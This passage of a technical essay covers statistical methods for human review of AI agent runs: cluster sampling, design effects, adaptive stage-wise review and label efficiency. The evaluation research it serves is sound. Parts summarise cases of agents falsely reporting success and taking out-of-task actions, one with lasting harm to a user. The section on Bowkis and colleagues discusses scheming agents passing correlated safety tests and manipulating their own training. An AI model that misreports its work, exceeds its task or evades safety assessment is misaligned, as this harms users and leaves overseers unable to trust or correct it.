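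Developers nevertheless usually collect comparisons because, as Zhao and Jun note, people tend to find them easier and more reliable than absolute scores. Some reviewers are stricter than others, so one may give a 60 to an answer that another would give an 80. This doesn't affect the gap between two answers' scores if the same person scores both, but it does if different people score them.

We can compare the two kinds of label using the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose a reviewer perceives each answer's reward with some random error and prefers the answer that seems better. The error usually assumed when deriving the Bradley-Terry formula has a variance of π²/6, or about 1.64. If the reviewer wrote down both perceived rewards as scores, the difference between them would have a variance of about 3.3. When the difference is instead estimated from many comparisons, the variance is 1/(p(1 − p))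 per label. The last row of the table assumes that reviewers' strictness varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 reward units.

| Labels for one pair | Variance, evenly split pair | Variance, pair with 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 4.0 | 11.1 |
| Two scores from the same reviewer | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Two scores from different reviewers | 7.8 | 7.8 |

For close pairs, a comparison is nearly as informative as two scores from one person and much more informative than scores from two people. For clear pairs, scores are more informative whether they come from one person or two. This assumes that reviewers can record what they perceive without adding error. If scoring is much harder than choosing, the advantage of scores shrinks or disappears.

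A company can use both independent scores and comparisons, because the information from them adds up in the same matrix. It can estimate how much each possible label would increase the logarithm of the matrix's determinant, divide that by the minutes the label takes, and ask for the label with the highest result. It first needs a small trial in which the same reviewers score some answers and compare others, because the best choice depends on how noisy their scores are.

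## What labels on steps reveal about whole runs

How much labels on single steps reveal about whole runs depends on how similar the steps in a run are and on the way wrong steps cause a run to fail.

### Steps in the same run resemble each other

Suppose the company wants to know what share of its agent's steps are wrong. If it drew steps at random from all 200,000, nearly every step would come from a different run, and each time the reviewer would have to find out what the task was and what the agent had already done. It takes less time to draw some runs at random and label a few random steps in each, which statisticians call two-stage sampling.

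National household surveys work the same way. As Yansaneh explains in *Overview of sample design issues for household surveys*, most surveys in developing countries first sample small areas, such as villages, and then households within them. This saves travel, but households in one village tend to have similar incomes, jobs and schooling, so the tenth interview there adds less information than the first.

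Steps in a run can be alike for similar reasons. An agent that misreads its instruction may do the wrong thing for the rest of the run, while on an easy task it may get every step right. The intraclass correlation, r, measures how alike the labels in a run are. If 1% of all steps are wrong and a reviewer has just found a wrong one, the chance that another random step from the same run is also wrong is

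0.01 + r × 0.99.

This is 1% if r is 0 (the steps are unrelated), about 21% if r is 0.2, and 100% if r is 1 (all the steps in a run have the same label).

Write σ² for the variance of a single label and m for the number of steps labelled in a run. Two labels from the same run have a covariance of rσ², so the sum of m labels has a variance of mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

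(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the correlation raises the variance compared with the same number of independent labels. For 20 steps and an r of 0.2, it is 4.8, so the 20 labels give as much information as 20 / 4.8 ≈ 4.2 independent labels. Labeling the second step in a run adds the equivalent of 0.67 independent labels, and labeling the twentieth adds 0.04. At this r, labeling every step of a run can never be equivalent to more than 1/r = 5 independent labels, however long the run is.

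### How many steps to label in each run

Suppose the company has 3,600 minutes of reviewer time and r is 0.2. A reviewer needs 5 minutes to become familiar with a run, plus 1 minute for each step.

| Steps labelled per run | Runs | Steps labelled in total | Design effect | Worth in independent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 1.0 | 600 |
| 4 | 400 | 1,600 | 1.6 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 360 | 1,800 | 1.8 | 1,000 |
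| 20 | 144 | 2,880 | 4.8 | 600 |

Reviewers who label one step per run spend 3,000 of the 3,600 minutes getting familiar with the runs. If they label 20 steps per run instead, they collect almost five times as many labels but learn no more about the error rate.

To find the best number of steps, let c₁ be the cost of getting into a run and c₂ the cost of labelling a step. A budget C then pays for C / (c₁ + c₂m) runs, and the variance of the overall average is

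(σ²/C) × (c₁ + c₂m) × [1 + (m − 1)r] / m.

After multiplying out, only two terms depend on m. One is c₁(1 − r)/m, which falls as m grows, and the other is c₂rm, which rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

best number of steps per run = √((c₁/c₂) × (1 − r)/r).

In the example, this is √(5 × 0.8/0.2) ≈ 4.5. The budget does not appear in the formula. As Yansaneh notes, it determines only how many clusters (here, runs) the sample includes.

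The company doesn't need the exact optimum, because any number from three to seven steps per run gives at least 95% as much information as the best one. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, found a similar tolerance for missing the optimum in eight national surveys of women's health and family planning. In Haiti, interviewers questioned 33 women per area when the optimum was 13, which made the standard error 11% larger than it could have been for the same money. The loss was 9% in Ethiopia and below 5% in the other six countries.

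Ignoring the design effect in the analysis is a more serious mistake. If the company labels every step in 144 runs, finds that 1% are wrong and treats its 2,880 labels as independent, it will calculate a standard error of 0.19 percentage points. The correct figure is 0.41 points, so its confidence interval will be less than half as wide as it should be.

These calculations treat the steps as draws from an unlimited process. There are actually 200,000 steps, and if the company only wants to describe those, it has no uncertainty about the ones it has read. Accounting for this lowers the variance by just 1.4% when the company reads 144 of 10,000 runs in full, so the simplification makes little difference. In a pilot with only 200 runs, reading 144 would lower the variance by 72%.

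### Finding out how alike the steps are

The company can estimate r from earlier labels, much as Aliaga and Ren do from earlier surveys. Suppose it has labelled five steps in each of many runs, and the averages for the runs have 1.8 times the variance that independent labels would give them. The design effect is then 1.8, and

r = (1.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.2.

The best number of steps to label per run depends on what the label measures. Across 48 household surveys, Aliaga and Ren report an average r of 0.06. It was 0.22 for whether a woman had medical help when giving birth, which depends on having a clinic nearby, and 0.02 for whether she wanted more children. With the company's costs, the best number of steps would be about 4 in the first case and 16 in the second. For an agent's steps, r may vary as much from one label to another. Misunderstandings of the instruction probably affect many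 steps in the same run, while misplaced clicks may be scattered over many runs. A company that wants to measure both has to compromise on one number, or label fewer steps per run for misunderstandings than for misplaced clicks.

The r of 0.2 in the example is an assumption, and values from household surveys don't help estimate r for an AI agent. The value can even be slightly negative. For example, if every error ends the run, no run can contain two. When r is negative, Aliaga and Ren's rule is to take everything in the clusters drawn, so the company would label every step of the chosen runs.

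### Runs of different lengths

The runs in the example all have 20 steps, but real runs vary in length. In OSReward, Sun and colleagues' benchmark of recorded computer work, runs range from about a dozen steps to a hundred, and failed runs are markedly longer than successful ones.

This can bias the estimate. Suppose 90% of runs have 10 steps each, and 1% of those steps are wrong. The other 10% have 100 steps each, and 5% of those are wrong. The long runs contain more than half of all steps, so the overall share of wrong steps is 3.1%. If the company selects runs with equal probability and labels four steps in each, only a tenth of its labels come from long runs, and the plain average of its labels is 1.4%.

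The company could correct this with inverse-probability weights. Yansaneh describes a design that makes the weights unnecessary by selecting each cluster with probability proportional to its size. A 100-step run is then ten times as likely to enter the sample as a 10-step run, but each of its steps is only a tenth as likely to be among the four that a reviewer labels. The two effects cancel out, so every step has the same chance of review.

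Many runs also have levels between the step and the whole run, such as the subtasks an agent gives its sub-agents. Steps in one subtask are probably more alike than steps in different subtasks. Suppose the correlation is 0.4 within a subtask and 0.1 between subtasks of the same run. Labeling four steps from one subtask then gives as much information as labeling 4 / 2.2 ≈ 1.8 independent steps, while labeling one step from each of four subtasks gives as much as 4 / 1.3 ≈ 3.1. Spreading labels across subtasks is therefore better unless starting a new subtask takes reviewers much longer than continuing in the same one. The answer to Critch and Krueger's question of where to place people in a hierarchy depends partly on such correlations and reviewing times.

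### From wrong steps to failed runs

Even if the company knows exactly what share of steps are wrong, it doesn't know how many runs fail. To work that out, it has to assume that reviewers can judge each step alone, that every failure shows in at least one step, and that errors combine in a known way.

Reviewers often can't judge a step without seeing the steps before it. Under the rules for labelling OSReward, an answer that the agent did not obtain or verify through the computer counts as a failure, even if it is correct. A reviewer who sees only the step in which the agent reports a price can't tell whether it looked the price up or guessed. Similarly, deleting a file may be fine if the agent made a copy ten steps earlier, and a click that has no effect may be the agent's fifth on the same button, but a reviewer can't see this from the step alone.

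Sun and colleagues measured how much the history matters to LLM judges. The judges normally saw the last five screenshots of a run and the text of all the agent's reasoning and actions. Without that text, their accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points on average, and 22.7% of their verdicts changed. Showing them the last three screenshots instead of five changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The judges relied partly on the agent's own account of its success, which also misled them, so the drop does not measure how much a careful human reviewer needs to read.

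The 5 minutes for getting familiar with a run are meant to cover this context. But if reviewers have to read everything that came before a step, labelling one random step out of 20 means reading 10.5 steps on average. They might as well label all the steps they read. The company then has to decide how far into each run reviewers should read, which the next section discusses.

### Failures that no single step contains

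Some runs fail because of something the agent didn't do. In one case from OSReward, the task required the agent to run a particular command. The agent reported success, but the command appears nowhere in the record. Every step it did take could be correct. Such omissions are easy to miss. In two-thirds of their mistakes in OSReward, the LLM judges accepted a run in which the agent had left the task incomplete.

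If reviewers labelled the agent's final claim of success as the wrong step, every omission would show in a step, but only someone who knew the rest of the run could recognise it. A random sample of four steps out of 20 also includes the last one only a fifth of the time. The company can have reviewers always read the last step, as long as it counts that label as one step in 20 when estimating the overall share of wrong steps.

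In other runs, each step is acceptable alone, but the steps together are not. If a customer tells an agent to spend at most $100, a $30 purchase is within the limit, but four of them exceed it. A report can fail because one sub-agent gave its figures in dollars and another in euros, even if each part is accurate. OSReward contains a milder example, in which an agent entered a plausible spreadsheet formula and saved the file successfully, but the result was zero when the source figures were not.

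More step labels would not reveal these failures. A company could label every step in every run, find no errors, and still have several percent of its runs fail. Labeling larger units helps if a single unit contains the whole conflict. For example, a reviewer who reads all four purchases together will notice the total.

### How errors add up

Suppose reviewers can judge each step correctly and a run fails whenever it contains a wrong one. If 1% of steps are wrong and errors are independent, the share of 20-step runs with at least one error is

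1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

If every step is wrong in 1% of runs and the other runs have no errors, the share of runs with an error is 1%. Both cases have the same share of wrong steps, so a company that labelled only one step per run could not tell them apart.

Labelling several steps per run lets the company estimate r, but the step error rate and r together still don't determine how many runs contain an error. One agent might make no mistakes in 95.2% of runs and get 21% of steps wrong in the other 4.8%, so about 5% of its runs contain an error. Another might get every step wrong in 0.2% of runs and 0.8% of steps wrong in the rest, so 15% of its runs contain an error. For both agents, 1% of steps are wrong and r is about 0.2. The share of runs with an error can differ because it depends on all 20 steps at once, while r only describes pairs of steps.

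Agents also recover from mistakes. If an agent repairs half of its errors, and the errors are independent, the failure rate in the first calculation drops from 18% to about 10%. The judging instructions in OSReward allow for recovery by stating that mistakes, detours and retries do not by themselves make a run a failure.

Annotators gave every successful run in OSReward an alignment score, which reflects whether the agent did anything outside the task. Of the 439 scores, 59 were 0.5 instead of 1, meaning that the agent had taken one or two minor actions it shouldn't have, such as putting an item in a shopping cart, without lasting effects. If the company counted every run with a wrong step as a failure, it would fail these 59 runs along with the 579 that really failed. That would raise the failure rate from 57% to 63%, even if no other successful run contained a wrong step.

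To measure how wrong steps relate to failures, the company could have people label the steps in a random sample of runs and also judge each run as a whole. It could then calculate what share of runs fail after one wrong step, or after several. The whole-run judgments alone would give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, so the relationship is useful mainly for predicting failures in runs that have only step labels. The relationship may also change with the next version of the agent.

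### What a verdict on the whole run leaves out

Judging whole runs requires no assumption about how errors combine. It also finds failures faster when each failed run contains only one wrong step. A reviewer who reads four of a failed run's 20 steps has a one-in-five chance of finding the wrong one. At 9 minutes per run and a true failure rate of 5.9%, the reviewer finds 0.08 failures per hour on average. Judging a whole run takes 15 minutes, so a reviewer finds 0.24 per hour that way, three times as many.

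The 3,600 minutes would be enough for 240 verdicts, which would estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. A reviewer who has read a whole run usually has some idea why it failed, but a verdict of "fail" doesn't record the reason.

For OSReward, Sun and colleagues had three annotators independently read every screenshot, thought and action in each run, label the run "success" or "fail", and write down their reasons. The annotators also tagged runs they judged failures with one or more kinds of error.

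| Kind of error | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and planning | The agent read the screen correctly but planned badly, stopped too early or kept repeating itself |
| Action | The plan was right, but the agent clicked in the wrong place or pressed the wrong key |
| Perception | The agent misread the screen or overlooked something on it, such as an error message |
| Memory | The agent forgot or contradicted something from earlier in the run |

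Successful runs received scores for alignment and efficiency instead. These scores can reveal harm in runs labeled successful. One agent completed its task but also took an action outside it that had a lasting effect on the user. Sun and colleagues treated that run as a safety concern and left it out of the alignment scores, so there are 439 scores for 440 successful runs.

The three annotators agreed on the verdict for 75% of the 1,128 runs they labelled. Two senior reviewers discussed each of the other runs and either settled on a verdict or discarded the run, which left 1,019 runs. The work took 800 hours, or about 47 minutes per remaining run. The verdicts alone would have taken most of that time, since an annotator has to read a run before judging it.

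Annotators tagged 86% of the failed runs with an error of reasoning or planning. This gives limited information because the category covers everything from missing knowledge of a program to giving up too soon. A run can also have several tags, which don't show which error was decisive or at which step it occurred. A company could ask its reviewers to also record the first wrong step. This would take little extra time and would show engineers where to look, except when the failure comes from a combination of steps or a missing step.

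Measuring how common each cause is takes many failures. The company's 240 random verdicts would include only about 14 failures, too few to distinguish a cause behind a third of failures from one behind half of them. The company could find more by reviewing the runs that its judge marked "doubtful", but those may have failed for different reasons than the failed runs the judge approved. On the hard recordings in OSReward, LLM judges missed errors of perception and action markedly more often than errors of planning. A tally of doubtful runs alone would therefore probably understate how common perception errors are. To correct for this, the company needs to review some of the approved runs too and weight each failure by the inverse of its run's probability of being selected for review.

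### When nobody can label the whole

The company can always check its inferences from steps against verdicts on whole runs. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a case where no such check is available. In this case, AI agents do much of the research into whether the next generation of agents is safe. The result is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Nobody can test this estimate by deploying a dangerous agent and seeing what happens, so people have to build it from many separate studies.

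Bowkis and colleagues argue that an assessment based on several studies can be badly wrong even if each study is correct within its stated uncertainty. In their example, an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming. If the papers are treated as independent, the risk looks low. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, they may all be misleading for the same reason, and the true risk is much higher.

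Suppose the company starts with a 50% probability that the new agent is scheming, and ten papers each report a test that a safe agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time. If the tests are independent, passing all ten lowers the probability to 0.1%. If they share a weakness, so that a scheming agent either passes all ten or fails all ten, passing them lowers it only to 33%. The ten papers then provide only as much evidence as one paper, just as ten steps from the same run provide only as much as one step when r is 1.

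Household surveys can estimate r because they cover hundreds of villages. A safety assessment has no comparable sample of earlier assessments with known outcomes. Bowkis and colleagues list several hard-to-measure sources of correlation: agents share training data and weights, human reviewers share biases, and studies share methods and assumptions. The correlations can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

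They add that groups of studies can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated. For example, if someone tosses two coins and notes whether they match, any two of these three results are independent, but any two together determine the third. Checking the studies in pairs could therefore miss the dependence.

This is a problem for proposals to supervise difficult work by breaking it into parts that people can judge. Some parts remain matters of judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Bowkis and colleagues accept that the division still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Their stronger objection is that each part of a safety assessment is a probability, and the total depends on how the parts are correlated, whereas the conclusion of a deductive argument is true if the premises are true and each step is valid.

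Relying on fewer studies would simplify the correlations, but someone would have to choose the studies. If an agent chooses them, the assessment depends on that agent's judgement of what matters. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from safety engineering, where Bayesian networks map which pieces of evidence depend on each other, though such a map includes only the dependencies its makers have thought of.

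The paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often correct studies lead to a wrong assessment. The size of the problem also depends on how much evidence an assessment needs, since there would be no results to combine if a single experiment were decisive. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing how well AI agents handle correlated evidence on sets of related events and on completed research projects that the agents have not seen, where the right answers are known.

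## Deciding step by step how far into a run to review

The early steps of a run help a reviewer decide whether to read the rest. If the first ten steps of a 20-step run went as expected, the judge's prediction for the last ten may be good enough, but those steps are harder to predict if the agent opened the wrong file in step 4. Two-stage sampling can't use this information because it sets the number of steps to review per run in advance.

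*Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues, 2026) shows how to react to such findings without biasing the estimate. The method divides each record into stages, which reviewers read in order without skipping any. In an agent's run, a stage could be a block of steps or a subtask. A random draw determines whether anyone reads the first stage, and after each stage another draw determines whether the reviewer continues. The probability of continuing can depend on everything the reviewer has found so far.

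### A correction at every stage

Suppose the company splits its 20-step runs into two halves, has reviewers score each half from 0 to 1, and wants to know the average total score. For one run, the judge predicts 0.8 for the first half and 0.7 for the second, or 1.5 in total. There is a 40% chance that someone reads the first half and a 20% chance that they read both.

The first half's true score is 0.6. Runs that start badly tend to continue badly, so a reviewer's score of 0.6 also lowers the forecast for the second half, say to 0.5, and the forecast for the total falls from 1.5 to 1.1. The second half's true score is also 0.6, so the true total is 1.2.

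The method starts from the judge's prediction and adds each change in the forecast, divided by the probability that a reviewer reads that far. If someone reads both halves, the run contributes

1.5 + (1.1 − 1.5) / 0.4 + (1.2 − 1.1) / 0.2 = 1.0.

| What the reviewer reads | Probability | Contribution of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 1.5 |
| First half only | 20% | 0.5 |
| Both halves | 20% | 1.0 |

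Weighted by probability, the three contributions average 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 1.2, which is the true total, although no single contribution equals it. As with a single correction, the average is right however bad the forecasts are, because the weighted changes add up, on average, to the difference between the first forecast and the truth.

For any number of stages, the contribution of a run is

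m₀ + Σₜ (Cₜ / Λₜ) × (mₜ − mₜ₋₁).

Here mₜ is the forecast of the total after stage t, Cₜ is 1 if a reviewer reads that far and 0 otherwise, and Λₜ is the probability of reading that far. With a single stage, this is the estimator of Zrnic and Candès, which applies inverse-probability weighting to the judge's errors.

The company has to set the probability of reviewing each stage before the reviewer sees that stage, and then follow the random draw even if the run looks interesting or the reviewer is tired.

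### How often to read on

If the forecasts are as good as the available information allows, nobody can tell from the earlier stages whether the next change will be up or down. The changes are then uncorrelated, and the variance of a run's contribution is

variance of m₀ + Σₜ average of (σₜ² / Λₜ),

where σₜ is the standard deviation of the change at stage t, given what the reviewer already knows. The first term doesn't depend on the reviews, so the company can only reduce the sum. For a fixed number of labels, the sum is smallest when the probability of reading as far as a stage is proportional to that stage's σ. This is Neyman allocation applied to stages instead of groups of outputs.

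A stage's σ measures how much its label changes the forecast for the whole run. The first half of a run can therefore have a large σ if it shows whether the agent understood the task, even when the first half's own score is easy to predict.

Suppose σ is 0.4 for the first half and 0.2 for the second, and the company can afford an average of 0.6 labels per run. The rule gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, so the part of the variance that depends on the labels is

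0.4² / 0.4 + 0.2² / 0.2 = 0.60.

If reviewers instead read 30% of runs from start to finish, which takes the same number of labels, it is

(0.4² + 0.2²) / 0.3 ≈ 0.67.

Stopping early thus saves 10% of the labels. It doesn't require reacting to what the reviewer sees, because σ for the second half is the same in every run. The table adds two cases with the same budget.

| σ of first half | σ of second half | Whole runs | Same probabilities for every run | Probabilities that depend on the first half |
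|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 in half of the runs, 0 in the others | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the second row, the first half of a run shows whether the rest is predictable. Reviewers can then stop halfway through the predictable runs and finish the others they start, which saves 25% of the labels compared with reading whole runs. A plan that can't react to the first half saves only about 3%. In practice, the company should still finish a few runs that look predictable, in case the forecast is wrong.

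Stopping early doesn't help in the last row. The second half of each run is more uncertain, but reviewers can reach it only by reading the first half, so the best plan is to read whole runs.

These figures count each half as one label. If a reviewer needs 5 minutes to get familiar with a run and 10 minutes to read each half, the first half takes 15 minutes and the second takes 10. The best probabilities are then proportional to σ divided by the square root of the review time. Accounting for review time lowers the saving in the first row of the table from 10% of the labels to about 5% of the reviewers' time.

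### Learning the rates in batches

The company has to estimate σ for each stage as labels come in, but updating the estimates after every label is awkward. *Batch-Adaptive Annotations for Causal Inference with Complex-Embedded Outcomes* (Nwankwo, Goldkind and Zhou, 2025) points out that human annotators finish at unpredictable times. Its method, which handles records with a single stage, therefore uses only two batches. Annotators label a random pilot batch, a model trained on those labels estimates where the uncertainty lies, and the second batch is selected using the improved probabilities.

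Chae and colleagues extend this to several stages. Reviewers read the pilot records from start to finish, since stopping early would provide less information about the later stages. The probabilities in the second batch are then adjusted to compensate for the pilot. Suppose the company puts a fifth of its runs in the pilot and has people review 30% of those. If the best probabilities for some kind of run are 40% and 20%, the second batch uses 42.5% and 17.5%, so that the averages over both batches are 40% and 20%.

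### Results from case notes and preference votes

Chae and colleagues developed the method for a nonprofit that helps homeless people find housing. Its outreach workers write a case note after every attempt to contact a client. The study covers 775 clients and divides their first year into two six-month stages. Social-work students and one of the researchers served as reviewers, coding how much progress the notes showed towards a housing application.

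A language model could have coded all of the roughly 40,000 notes, but it made systematic mistakes. In an earlier sample, people found milestones such as a completed appointment in 4.6% of notes, while Gemma 3 12B found them in only about 1% before any training on the experts' labels.

The researchers wanted to know how clients would have fared with more frequent outreach. A client's record is more relevant to this question if their actual outreach was closer to the proposed level. Each record's weight is therefore how many times as common such a history would be under the proposed policy as it was in reality. The best probability of reviewing a record is proportional to this weight multiplied by the standard deviation of the label.

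To measure the savings, the researchers repeatedly drew 600 clients, hid some of the labels and compared the method with random annotation. They also tested it on votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Each stage was one prompt in a user's session, and the label was whether the user found at least one of two answers acceptable. The what-if question was how the votes would change if the site showed pairs of closed models, pairs of open-weight models and mixed pairs equally often. The table shows how many labels the method saved for the same width of confidence interval.

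| Target quantity | Budget (share of all labels) | Fewer labels than random annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in housing placement | 30–50% | 26–31% |
| Progress towards a housing application | 30–60% | 25–28% |
| Acceptable answers on LMArena | 30–50% | 37–48% |

On LMArena, showing the three kinds of pair equally often would have lowered the average score per session by about 0.01. With 30% of the labels, random annotation had a typical error of 0.0086, nearly as large as the effect, compared with 0.0033 for the optimised design.

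None of these records are runs of AI agents. Most of the savings also do not come from deciding when to stop reading. Housing placement has a label only in the last stage, so it had no earlier score to learn from. On LMArena, only 10,196 of 108,304 sessions had a second vote, so about nine out of ten sessions had nothing further to read.

The savings came largely from the what-if weights. When Chae and colleagues set review probabilities for the case notes by uncertainty alone, as Zrnic and Candès do, they achieved little of the gain. In the LMArena results, a milder policy that only tilted the choice towards open-weight pairs had more even weights, and the published interval widths imply a saving of about 9–17% instead of 37–48%. A company that only wants to know how its existing runs went would weight them all equally, so it should expect smaller savings than those in the table.

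The confidence intervals may also be slightly too narrow. In a simulator fitted to the case notes, where the true answer was known, the method's 95% intervals contained it 91% to 94% of the time.

### When selecting whole runs is safer

The researchers compared stage-by-stage review directly with whole-record review only for progress towards a housing application. The two did about equally well. The typical error of stage-by-stage review ranged from 11% lower to 21% higher than that of whole-record review, depending on the budget, and the interval widths differed by at most 2%.

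The likely reason is that the design had no reliable way to compare the uncertainty of the two stages. Without a pilot for this outcome, it estimated uncertainty from the variation among the language model's labels within each six-month stage, and that estimate may be too high for one stage and too low for the other.

Selecting whole runs is less sensitive to errors in the estimates. It needs only one number per run, √(σ₁² + σ₂²), to decide which runs to review more often. If every estimate is twice as large as it should be, the error cancels when the company scales the probabilities to its budget. Stage-by-stage review also shifts labels between stages, so it works less well if the estimates are wrong by different factors.

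In the example with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.2, suppose the company estimates the 0.2 as 0.1. It then reads the first half of 48% of runs and the second half of 12%. The label variance rises from 0.60 to 0.67, which eliminates the advantage over reading whole runs. If the company's estimate is 0.05, the variance rises to 0.90.

In the simulator, where the same process generated the language model's labels in both stages, stage-by-stage review had 1% to 20% lower error than whole-record review and 1% to 17% narrower intervals. Chae and colleagues suggest using a pilot to rescale the uncertainty estimates for each stage separately. For pass/fail labels, the company can also estimate the probability p of a pass at each stage and use √(p(1 − p)). Without such a check, selecting whole runs is safer.

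### Reading a stage to reach the next one

A stage can be worth reading because it gives access to later stages. Suppose half of the company's runs enter data and the other half issue refunds. In data-entry runs, σ is 0.2 for the first half of the run and 0 for the second. In refund runs, the first half is a routine search for the customer's order, with a σ of 0.1, and the second half is a payment, with a σ of 0.4.

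If the company considers only the first half when deciding which runs to start, it will start data-entry runs twice as often as refund runs. But nobody can check the payment in a refund run without reading the search first. The full rule of Chae and colleagues takes this into account. When a later stage is more uncertain than the one before it, the rule treats both as a block with the average of their variances. For a refund run, that gives

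√((0.1² + 0.4²) / 2) ≈ 0.29,

so the company should start refund runs about one and a half times as often as data-entry runs. With 0.6 labels per run, the label variance is 0.26, compared with 0.32 if the company looks only at the first half.

Myopic selection picks whatever is most useful now and ignores what that choice makes possible later. The resulting loss can be much larger when reviewers can open the parts of a run in any order.

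### A root, a gate and four leaves

In *Choosing What to Observe*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) study an artificial task of this kind. It has eight parts, and the reader may open only three. One of four leaves holds the answer to a yes/no question. A root shows which of two gates matters, and that gate shows which of its two leaves holds the answer. The remaining part is irrelevant.

An agent's record can have a similar structure. The plan at the root might show which sub-agent produced the final figures, and that sub-agent's log might show which of two spreadsheets it used. Any error would be in that spreadsheet, but the reviewer has to know which of the two to check.

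In the simplest version of the task, each part is equally likely to read yes or no, and every reading is accurate. Without opening anything, the reader guesses and is right 50% of the time. Opening the root leaves this at 50%, because the root shows where the answer is but not what it is. Opening a leaf raises it to 62.5%, because the leaf holds the answer a quarter of the time and the reader still has to guess otherwise. A reader who looks only one step ahead therefore starts with a leaf.

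| Parts opened | Accuracy with leaves only | Accuracy with the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 62.5% (any leaf) |
| 2 | 62.5% | 75% (root, then a leaf on that side) |
| 3 | 68.75% | 100% (root, gate, leaf) |

The leaves in this task are unmarked, so a reader who opens three of them doesn't know which one to believe. Even a reader who could recognise the right leaf on sight would reach only 87.5% accuracy with three leaves, because the right leaf would be unopened a quarter of the time.

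Liu and colleagues ran several selection rules as computer programs on 160 cases with three reads each. In some cases the root or a gate was unreliable, or yes and no were not equally likely, so even perfect planning did not always lead to the answer.

| Selection rule | Correct answers out of 160 |
|---|---|
| Root and both gates, never a leaf | 69 |
| Random choice | 98 |
| Largest immediate gain in accuracy | 117 |
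| Largest immediate reduction in uncertainty | 123 |
| Planning two reads ahead | 130 |
| Following the root and the gate to a leaf | 138 |
| Planning all three reads | 140 |

Both short-sighted rules did better than random choice but much worse than full planning. Following the root and the gate did almost as well as full planning, and the researchers calculated that the two have the same expected accuracy in these cases. A company that knows how its agents organise their records may therefore not need a planning algorithm. It can tell reviewers to read the plan first, then the log of the sub-agent that mattered, and then the output.

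Reading only for orientation was the worst approach, because a reviewer who spends all the available time on plans and logs has none left to check the parts of the run they point to.

The root's value also depends on its accuracy. If the root points to the correct side only 80% of the time and everything else is reliable, following it to a leaf gives 90% accuracy. If it is right half the time, it carries no information, and the same path gives 75%. An agent's plan may likewise differ from what the agent then does, so the company should compare some plans with complete records before relying on them.

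### Changing the plan as time runs out

The best item to read first depends on how many reads are left. In another task from *Choosing What to Observe*, a field on a form shows which of two price tables applies. With two reads left, it is best to open the field and then the table that applies. With only one left, opening the field gives 50% accuracy, while opening either table gives 75%.

None of five open-weight vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, ever made this switch correctly. Each was tested on 40 pairs of situations that differed only in the number of reads left. Most kept opening the field when they no longer had time to use its contents. In a separate test, GPT-5 mini switched correctly in all 48 pairs when it had both the image and a map of the form.

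Three of the open-weight models also attempted the task with the root and gates. Their first choices lowered expected accuracy by less than one percentage point, but their second and third choices together lowered it by 22 to 27 points. In one case, a model correctly opened the root, then skipped the gate and opened two leaves that contradicted each other. A company that lets a model direct its reviewers should therefore test the whole sequence of choices, with different amounts of time remaining. The study had no human readers, so it doesn't show whether people make the same mistakes.

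### Planning several batches of labels

Exact planning quickly becomes impractical as the number of parts and reads grows, because the planner has to consider every order in which a reviewer could open the parts and every result they could find. With five parts, two reads and yes/no results, there are at most 91 situations to evaluate. With 20 parts and five reads, the maximum is about 60 million, though different orders often lead to the same situation.

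*Adaptive Labeling for Efficient Out-of-distribution Model Evaluation* (Mittal, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses simulation instead. The goal is to measure how well a model performs on cases unlike those already labeled. In medicine, for example, labels exist only for patients whose doctors ordered a test, and a model that does well on those patients may do badly on others.

The method treats labelling as a sequence of decisions. It keeps a probability distribution over the model's performance, which becomes more precise with each new batch of labels. To choose a batch, it simulates which labels might come back and how they would change the distribution, then adjusts the choice to minimise the uncertainty that will remain when labelling ends. A batch can therefore be worth labelling because it makes later batches more useful. The method differentiates through the simulated sequence to find how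 to improve the selection without trying every possible batch.

On synthetic and real datasets, planning just one step ahead did substantially better than rules borrowed from active learning. This doesn't show that longer plans do even better. One step may be enough when each output is useful by itself, but finding the root in the task above requires planning further ahead. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025), a longer version of the paper, uses the same approach to estimate both a model's performance and the average effect of an intervention.

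Even a good plan for choosing which parts to read can also be worse than reading everything. Liu and colleagues tested the model Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about 30 scanned forms. It answered 25 questions correctly when given the whole page at full resolution, but only 21 when given a blurred overview from which it chose two sections to view in detail. With only 30 forms, this difference could be due to chance, but choosing sections also took three calls to the model instead of one and used about twice as much input. People who review short runs may likewise spend more time deciding what to read than they save by skipping the rest.

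## Training on labels for parts or for whole outputs

A company that trains its agent on human labels wants each hour of review to improve the model as much as possible. It can have people judge single steps, larger parts or finished runs. Labels on parts did better in most experiments, but none compared the levels using equal hours of human review, and several used a language model in place of human reviewers.

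A rough calculation shows why labels for parts might do better. Suppose a reviewer spends 15 minutes judging a 20-step run that the judge marked "doubtful", and half of these runs fail. The verdict then carries one bit of information. If the run failed and every step was equally likely to be the first wrong one, naming that step adds log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, or 2.2 bits on average across all runs. If naming the step takes one more minute, the reviewer supplies about 12 bits an hour instead of 4. When 95% of runs fail, the verdict carries only 0.3 bits, while the location of the mistake adds 4.1 on average. But a model may not learn equally well from every bit, so the question needs experiments.

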